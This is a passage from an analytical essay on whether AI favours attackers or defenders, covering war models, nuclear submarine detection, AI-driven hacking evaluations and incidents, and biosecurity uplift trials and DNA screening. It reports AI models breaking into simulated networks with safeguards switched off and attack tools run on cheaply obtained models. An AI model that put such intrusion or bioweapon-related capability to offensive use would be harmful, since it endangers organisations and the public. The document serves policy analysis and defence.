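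In the fuller versions of the model, states choose how many weapons to buy. They do best when defense is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attack becomes easier, keeping the peace takes more weapons, until the states go to war. These wars are largest when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, because extra weapons then have the most effect on who wins. If attack becomes easier still, states buy fewer weapons and wars end sooner.

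Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, whose warlords fought for more than a century, partly because none of them could conquer and hold much territory. In the late sixteenth century, new weapons and better organization made conquest easier, and three successive leaders united the country. More than 250 years of peace followed. Ancient China also had a long period of warring states, which ended when Qin conquered the other states in nine years.

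The model averages the winner's gains with the loser's losses, so the average can rise even when the conquered people are ruined. Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders often overestimate how easy attack will be, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. They add that uniting states by agreement is better than uniting them by war. The model also assumes that quick wars do little damage, which is wrong for nuclear weapons because a nuclear war could end within hours and kill hundreds of millions of people.

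Still, the model gives reason to worry about technologies that help attackers only moderately. If defense is strong today, they could leave states paying for larger armies and fighting longer wars. A much bigger advantage for attackers might eventually leave states better off, but only because some had conquered the others.

### Does the balance ever change for long?

All this may matter less if new technology seldom changes the balance between offense and defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) supports this view with a graph of the world's war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

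Tabarrok finds similar stability in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking, and viruses and ransomware have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

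He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier for everyone therefore also makes everyone easier to attack, so it may not change who has power over whom.

One reply, O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that the balance describes a particular pair of opponents and that worldwide war deaths don't measure it. Deaths can rise when defense is strong, as they did in the trenches of the First World War. In the formula *H* = *N* × *p* × *h*, war deaths are the total harm, *H*. That total can stay the same while attackers become much more likely to succeed (*p*), if they also attack less often (*N*) or kill fewer people each time (*h*).

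Even a temporary advantage can do permanent damage. Castles protected their owners for centuries until cannons could knock down the walls. Better fortresses came later, but they did little for owners who had already lost their land. O'Keefe notes that many states in history have completely dominated or destroyed other societies. A long-run average can look stable even though some of the groups in it no longer exist.

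O'Keefe also finds that the deadliest wars on the graph have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each century since then have. A reader of his essay suggested another explanation, that wars used to be local. Suppose a war kills 4 percent of the people in the countries that fight it. If those countries have 1 percent of the world's population, it kills 40 of every 100,000 people worldwide. If they have half the world's population, it kills 2,000. This could explain the trend even if weapons hadn't become deadlier. Either explanation gives reason to worry about the worst possible war.

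Some of the most dangerous weapons don't appear on the graph because nobody has used them. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, the writer Gwern Branwen gave the example of bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. Only a few governments have been able to build such weapons, and they had no reason to poison a planet they wanted to live on. Their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger and more varied group of people would do.

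Tabarrok's explanation also doesn't cover the person his post begins with, someone who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon and destroy the world. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that this person isn't also a defender. He has no territory to hold and may not care whether he survives. O'Keefe says much the same about a hostile AI, which could make the air poisonous to humans without harming itself.

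The evidence does support a narrower version of Tabarrok's claim. Among states, which have land and people to protect, six centuries of new weapons have given attackers many temporary advantages but apparently no permanent one. That history is a good reason to doubt that AI will let aggressive states win every war from now on, but a poor reason to expect safety from lone attackers, because until recently they had little access to the most destructive technologies.

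The evidence on hacking is weaker than it looks because stability took constant work. Tabarrok himself reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020. If defenders had stopped spending, the same technology might have produced a very different result. Fraud also rose in England and Wales, even as computer break-ins became less common.

### Could AI threaten nuclear retaliation?

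A temporary advantage, even one lasting only a few weeks, would be most dangerous if it let one state destroy all of another's nuclear weapons. In 1978 Jervis imagined a world in which both superpowers relied on submarines but had become very good at finding each other's. He thought this unlikely, but if it happened, a peaceful state could reassure its rival by choosing not to threaten the rival's submarines. However, he expected that a state that knew it was peaceful would find it hard to believe its search for submarines frightened anyone.

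AI could make such a world more likely by searching satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound for missile launchers and submarines that human analysts would miss. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Cheap technology can threaten some of these forces too. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, but the attack did not hit Russia's submarines or missile silos.

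In the earlier example, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten hidden warheads had a 35 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI raised the chance for each warhead to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all ten would rise to 90 percent. The danger could be greater because the chances may not be independent. A program that learns to recognize one disguised missile truck will probably recognize others of the same kind. If a single method has a 90 percent chance of working and would reveal all ten warheads, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, even if the chance for each warhead stays at 90 percent.

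However, a country trying to retaliate has an advantage over most defenders, because its attacker must find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons at about the same time, whereas a hacker needs only one way into a company. A single surviving submarine may be able to destroy dozens of cities. AI can also help hide weapons, for instance by planning unpredictable patrol routes or making more convincing decoys. A country that keeps weapons in submarines, trucks and silos would be hard to disarm even if AI made one of the three vulnerable. Smaller nuclear states, which may depend on a few missile trucks, have more reason to worry.

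States may react long before anyone can carry out such an attack. In a 2018 RAND Corporation study that drew on consultations with experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear stability may depend as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. A government that fears losing its missiles might build more of them, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack. Planning to launch on warning would make a false alarm like the one about Tampa much more dangerous, because officers could no longer wait to see whether anything exploded. Automating the launch decision would also remove the chance for someone to doubt the warning. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't limit the use of AI to find the other side's submarines.

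## Is AI helping hackers or defenders more?

Hacking provides the best evidence so far on whether AI helps both sides equally and whether institutions adopt it in time, two of the four conditions. This is because researchers can test whether a model can break into a copy of a company's network, while nobody can safely test whether AI would find every nuclear submarine. Software makers also announce many of the flaws they fix, and governments count serious attacks.

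### What the newest models can do

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender who finds the flaw can fix it without writing an exploit. An AI model that was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them would therefore help defenders more than attackers.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software, and described it as a leap in both skills. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found clear evidence of a leap only in developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mostly measures this skill. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13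 months. Only one of the benchmarks explicitly tests defensive work, so the index can't show whether defenders gained as much.

The model's effect on finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 organizations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so these organizations were probably searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

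The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI models were already very good at finding flaws. The result also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, in which defenders who search thoroughly leave little for anyone else to find.

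Epoch AI thinks defenders gained mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws matter. Suppose two tools find the same 20 real flaws in a company's software, but one also raises 80 false alarms and the other only 20. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report, the false alarms waste 160 hours with the first tool and 40 with the second. A small team may have time to use the second tool but not the first.

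Newer models have gone much further. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now broken into Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

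AISI spent five months building a test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. All three models came out between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

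However, nobody was defending the network, and AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection on a real network. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows how strong an attacker can be against a defender who does nothing, as some companies do for weeks at a time.

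### Why attackers can leave more of the work to AI

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. As Martin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI system can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often don't get such clear feedback, since a quiet week may mean that a new security measure worked or that nobody attacked.

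Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A bad patch or security rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Suppose an attacker and a hospital use the same AI agent, which makes the right move 99 percent of the time. In 1,000 moves, it makes about ten mistakes. The attacker may lose almost nothing from them. But if each good change to the hospital's network saves $500 and each mistake causes a $100,000 outage, the hospital saves $495,000 and loses $1 million. The hospital would do better without the agent until the error rate fell below about one in 200.

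The hospital could have someone approve every change, but at ten minutes each, 1,000 changes would take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The attacker and the hospital have access to equally capable agents, but only the attacker can use one at full speed.

A small experiment gives Chismon's argument some support. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and each match lasted fifteen minutes. The 23 matches gave 46 team results:

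| What the team achieved | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in its own | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept all services running and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the loosest measure, but their advantage disappeared when they also had to keep the computer working. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available, whether because of the repair or for some other reason.

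Balassone and colleagues conclude that their experiment challenges the claim that AI favors attackers. The challenge is weak, because failing to find a significant difference among 46 results doesn't show that the two sides were equal. The tasks also weren't equally hard, since defenders started with full control of their own computer while attackers had only its address. The model tested is far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. Better models may break fewer services when making repairs, which would weaken Chismon's argument.

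Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for tasks that can do little damage, such as summarizing reports of new threats. Before automating anything riskier, an organization should consider how many systems a mistake would affect, how important they are, and whether someone could undo the mistake. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system that should eventually let AI agents find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services.

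His colleague Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, was more optimistic at a conference in London. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, he said the government was using AI to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. The two officials don't really contradict each other. It is fairly clear when a search for flaws has succeeded, and defenders can search a copy of the software without disturbing anyone.

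### Proving that software is safe

Some defensive work provides feedback at least as clear as an attacker gets. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing a million inputs can still miss the one that makes the program fail. Because the checker either accepts or rejects the proof, an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds.

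People have rarely formally verified software because it takes so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Murphy and Stone note that people often expect AI to make it possible to verify all software. They think this may happen at some well-equipped companies but doesn't match the situation at most others.

If AI did make verification easy, defenders could use proofs to rule out whole classes of flaws. A stronger attacker would then have no better chance than a weak one of finding a flaw of that kind. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is equivalent to defenders having found the last such flaw.

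But each proof covers only specific properties of a program. A program proven never to read memory it shouldn't could still check passwords incorrectly. No proof can protect a company whose employee gives away a password. Companies also have to install the verified version, and many depend on old custom software that nobody is trying to verify.

Proofs are one of many possible effects of AI. In a 2025 study for CSET, the Georgetown research center, Andrew Lohn sorts these effects into five groups: changes to the systems people use, ways to make those systems harder to attack, the tactics of attack and defense, attackers' incentives, and conflict between states. Many of the effects could help both attackers and defenders. For example, AI could replace careless employees, but the AI systems may have weaknesses of their own. Removing manual controls could make a power station harder to interfere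 with in normal times but harder to run during an attack.

Lohn thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can slow attackers down and put obstacles in their way. For that to happen, AI must reliably perform tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. He considers that outcome far from guaranteed.

### Flaws found, flaws patched and systems updated

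A software flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone finds it, the software maker writes a patch, and the owner of each affected system installs it. AI has had very different effects on these three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Researchers and software makers | Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August |
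| Patching flaws | Software makers | They issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026 |
| Updating systems | Every owner | Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of updating within two weeks |

The disclosure figures come from a study by Google's threat researchers, which Greig (2026) describes in *Google*. They only roughly measure the flaws found, because a company can fix a flaw without announcing it. The last figure is from a 2025 government survey that Murphy and Stone cite. It is also imperfect, because a small firm with no written policy may still let its computers update automatically, and a large firm may ignore the policy it has.

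Finding more software flaws can make an organization less safe if it can't install patches faster. Suppose a hospital's software makers release 90 relevant patches a month, and its staff can test and install 100. If AI doubles the number of patches to 180, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. The software is getting safer by the first two measures, but the hospital now has hundreds of unpatched flaws that anyone can read about.

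The hospital may not need to install all 960 patches at once, because attackers exploit very few flaws. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026. The US cybersecurity agency counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws by late September, so attackers exploited roughly one in 500. If AI could reliably identify the most urgent tenth of the patches, the hospital would have only 18 to install quickly each month. Better judgment about which flaws matter, which Epoch AI saw in Mythos Preview, may therefore be more useful than finding more flaws.

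Still, defenders may have very little time to install urgent patches. In early 2026, an AI agent built by the security firm Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and five more groups joined within a week. A business that installed the patch on the last day of a two-week limit would have followed its policy but been exposed for ten days after the attacks began. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-connected systems within hours.

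Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploited flaws to fast attacks on serious flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published patches than to discover new flaws. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

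Slow updating did great damage long before attackers had AI. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, causing over $4 billion in losses. That was about 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 the attackers received in ransom, so the profit from a crime is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

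The credit-reporting company Equifax lost the records of about 148 million Americans in the same year. On March 6, the makers of a program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. The US government warned Equifax, which told its staff and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July.

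Equifax had an IT department, a security executive and regular audits. Years earlier, an audit had found eight problems with how it installed patches and had recommended keeping an accurate list of its computers and software. Equifax never acted on the recommendations. A program that searched the company's network for forgotten software might have helped, but better AI for writing patches would not have, because the patch already existed.

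### Attacking firms that weren't worth the trouble

Murphy and Stone call companies like this "trailing-edge organizations". In the British survey they cite, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Until now, the scarcity of skilled attackers has protected most such companies.

An attack is worth making if the expected takings exceed the cost. Imagine a region with three kinds of firm, all with weak security:

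| Type of firm | Number of firms | Expected takings per attack | Worth attacking if it costs $5,000? | Worth attacking if it costs $200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 100 | $3,000 | No | Yes |
| Small | 1,000 | $300 | No | Yes |

Criminals attack only the ten large firms when an attack costs $5,000 in skilled labor, but all 1,110 firms when the cost falls to $200. In the formula *H* = *N* × *p* × *h*, the number of attempts (*N*) rises 111-fold, while the average harm (*h*) falls because most of the new victims are small.

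If we apply the ratio form only to attacks that happen, it can't show that more firms are being attacked. Doubling the abilities of both a criminal and a large firm may leave the odds between them unchanged, but a small firm that used to face no attacks now faces its first. Free access to the same AI helps that small firm only if someone sets it up and uses it.

The $200 in the example is close to the $168 median cost of breaking into AISI's simulated network, but a real criminal also has to choose victims, avoid the police and collect the money, and most attempts may fail. These obstacles could keep many small firms unprofitable to attack for some time. On the other hand, the simulated network was better protected than many small businesses are.

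Murphy and Stone expect AI to encourage attacks in two other ways. People without technical training could carry them out, so there would be more attackers. Investigators could also find it harder to identify who was responsible. They now look for habits, such as a group's reuse of its own programs or its working hours, but an AI agent can write new programs and work around the clock. This would reduce the chance of punishment, which was already very low for online crime.

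Defenders will probably find new clues in time. Murphy and Stone accept this but expect attackers to benefit first. Criminals who use the same AI agent may also leave similar traces, which could help a company block them even if the police can't tell one criminal from another.

### Have attacks increased?

For most of 2026, the feared surge in attacks didn't appear. In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In late September Martin reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

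British figures for the year to August 2026 fit this picture. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Most successful attacks used familiar methods. The agency had counted 204 nationally significant incidents in its previous annual review, so serious attacks may have become less common, though such counts also depend on what victims report and how officials classify it.

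Google's count of exploited flaws had already begun to rise. It averaged about 18 a month over eight months (141 in total), up from about 11 a month in 2025 (127 in total). The two sets of figures can both be right, because attackers can exploit more flaws without causing more national emergencies.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that security testers had developed to let AI agents probe their clients' networks, and ran them with cheap open models or illegally bought access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

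Some of this increase may come from hackers using AI for attacks they used to carry out by hand, so total attacks may have risen by less. The NCSC also said the attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI agents make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter.

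An AI agent can be much more likely to succeed than a human attacker with the same skills, because it can search more thoroughly. Suppose a company has left one of its 1,000 computers unprotected. A human attacker who has time to check 20 of them has a 2 percent chance of finding it. An agent that checks all 1,000 will find it. The company could run the same search and protect the computer, perhaps for a few dollars. The equal-access argument is strongest here, because the defender knows where its computers are and needs no one's permission to check them. But it has to search before the attacker does, and search again whenever something changes.

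A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people can still do things AI can't, such as bribing an employee or interfering with physical equipment. If so, a company could eliminate most of its software flaws and still lose to a well-funded attacker, while a criminal who relies only on cheap AI would have to find another target.

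Cheap AI tools are also hard to withdraw. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. About 90 percent first appeared after the program was removed from GitHub, the website where programmers could download it. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel moved to a new address could be counted twice, and some users may be legitimate security testers.

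The tools can also become more dangerous when someone connects them to a better model. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models are four to six months behind the most capable ones, and that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach abilities like those in the Zero Energy test during 2027. That gives most organizations about a year at best to find their forgotten computers and speed up their updates, which is less time than Equifax had between its auditors' advice and the attack.

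## Would biology protect people as well as it endangers them?

A software maker can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. The nearest equivalent for people is a vaccine, and even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed faster than any before them, took most of a year to reach the public. Critics of equal access therefore think the argument for it fails most clearly in biology.

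### How long a defense takes

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to succeed only once. Defenders then have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, design a vaccine or drug, test it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine gives an idea of how long this takes:

| Step | Date | Days since the genome's publication |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists published the virus's genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
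| Moderna settled on a design | January 13, 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer got a dose | March 16, 2020 | 65 |
| The large trial began | July 27, 2020 | 198 |
| US regulators authorized the vaccine | December 18, 2020 | 342 |
| Half the world's people had received a dose of some COVID-19 vaccine | around November 2021 | about 660 |

The first known patients had fallen ill in December 2019, so about a month had already passed before the first row.

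Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days before authorization, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. Scientists designed it this quickly partly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years, so AI might save much more time against a less familiar disease. There is still no HIV vaccine, for example, after four decades of research.

Testing is harder to speed up. Moderna's large trial had about 30,000 people, half of whom got a placebo, and the researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19 to compare the two groups. AI can help choose promising vaccine candidates, find volunteers and analyze the results, but it can't make an immune system respond in an hour or reveal a side effect before it happens.

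Making and delivering the doses took almost as long as all the earlier steps combined. AI can help plan factories and shipments, but someone still has to build the factories and keep the vaccine cold. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments could still do much better than in 2020. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants a vaccine to be ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. For COVID-19, that would have been April 20, 2020, when confirmed deaths worldwide stood at about 170,000. They had reached about 1.7 million by the time US regulators authorized Moderna's vaccine. But in August 2025 the US health department canceled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes. An RNA biologist writing in War on the Rocks (2026) urged Congress to restore mRNA research funding,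 though he co-founded a group that promotes the technology.

Late defenses can still save many lives. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year.

### The evidence that attackers have the advantage

In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that one study suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. The study is RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. According to a summary, Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), it identifies five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers:

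- Diseases spread faster than defenders can develop and distribute treatments.
- Making something dangerous costs far less than protecting everyone from it.
- Attackers can choose one disease, place and time, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

The fifth difference favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide. Turner thinks this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

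The list doesn't measure how much each difference matters, so the defenders' one advantage could outweigh the other four for as long as hardly anyone outside a well-equipped laboratory can make a dangerous disease. The claim about failure is also too simple, because an attacker who fails may injure himself or attract the police, and defenders who miss the first cases can often still contain an outbreak. Turner adds that the study isn't mainly about AI, so it only weakly supports a prediction about what AI will do.

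Still, the time it takes to protect billions of people is a serious problem for the equal-access argument. Suppose AI makes an attacker and a vaccine designer ten times faster at all their computer work. The attacker may be able to do something he couldn't before, while the vaccine arrives a few days sooner.

Access to specialized biology software is already fairly equal. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the most capable AI tools for biology, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 tools. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher said governments could create tiers of access that reserve the most sensitive data for legitimate scientists. Restrictions could also slow medical research, including vaccine research.

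### Answering questions and doing the work

AI models are very good at answering questions about biology. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94 percent of virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models.

They can also pass this ability on to novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology tests. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so the novices sometimes made the results worse.

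Laboratory work is different, because a person has to handle liquids, keep equipment clean and notice when something looks wrong. Earlier public studies of AI help with such work had involved ten people at most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly divided into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safeguards turned off. Over eight weeks, participants used materials chosen for safe training to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

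| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three main tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

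The low success rates surprised almost everyone. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 forecasters and specialists. On average, they expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to complete the main tasks.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

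Even a small benefit at each step can add up over a long project. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 20 percent chance of completing each. His chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,100. If AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, his overall chance rises more than fivefold, to about 1 in 580, but he will still almost certainly fail. With the upper figure of 2.62, his chance would be about 1 in 25, and with the lower figure of 0.74, AI would reduce his chance. The trial is therefore consistent with a very wide range of effects on a whole project.

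The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends running such trials every six months and including trials with experts, who can tell when a model is wrong and ask better questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps experts work faster or lets beginners do things they otherwise couldn't. Because AI agents can now operate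 some laboratory equipment, beginners' lack of manual skill may protect people less in the future than it did in 2025.

### Why have there been so few attacks?

Few groups are known to have tried to kill people with disease, and most of them failed. The most famous example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had about 10,000 members in Japan, hundreds of millions of dollars, and a leader who had done graduate work in virology. From 1990 it tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons, but these attempts aren't known to have killed anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a strain used in vaccines, which was harmless to people.

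The cult had more success with chemistry. It made the nerve gas sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum's failures are good evidence that money, recruits and years of effort aren't enough to make a biological weapon. Policing had little to do with those failures, because the police left the cult largely alone until 1995. The cult attacked the subway two days before the police planned to raid its buildings. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), found that the cult kept trying despite repeated accidents and failures. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed eventually than in any single attempt.

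However, Aum's experience doesn't show that a similar group would fail today. Some of its problems came from poor advice and mistakes that nobody noticed, and AI might help with both. Other problems, such as careless work and a leader members were afraid to contradict, would probably remain.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax defenses at an Army laboratory, but he died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, one skilled person with the right materials succeeded where a rich cult had failed. This fits Amodei's view that the public has been protected because few people have both the motive and the ability to carry out such attacks.

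Tabarrok's evidence that cheaper genome reading hasn't led to more attacks is weaker than it seems. Reading genomes helps doctors identify a disease, but a terrorist who could read genomes cheaply would still have to do the laboratory work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at.

A long period without a catastrophe also does little to rule out a small yearly risk. Scientists have been able to alter genes for roughly 50 years, and nobody has used this ability to start a pandemic deliberately. If the risk had been 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding such an attack for 50 years would have been only about 0.5 percent, so the risk was almost certainly lower. But at 2 percent a year, the chance would have been 36 percent, and the same yearly risk would make an attack more likely than not over the next 50 years. AI could also raise the risk above its past level.

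### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model can give advice but can't supply DNA. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from companies, which can check whether an order matches part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer is legitimate. These checks, like guarding plutonium, work even if everyone has the same AI model.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the screening systems. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the laboratory. Violators can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October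 2027.

The new US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover laboratories and individuals without federal funding. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two existing bills into one that covers every supplier. The government hasn't given NIST enough money for its new duties, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening DNA orders only one of many tools and asks for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

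Other countries' rules matter too, because DNA is easy to ship. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the American market.

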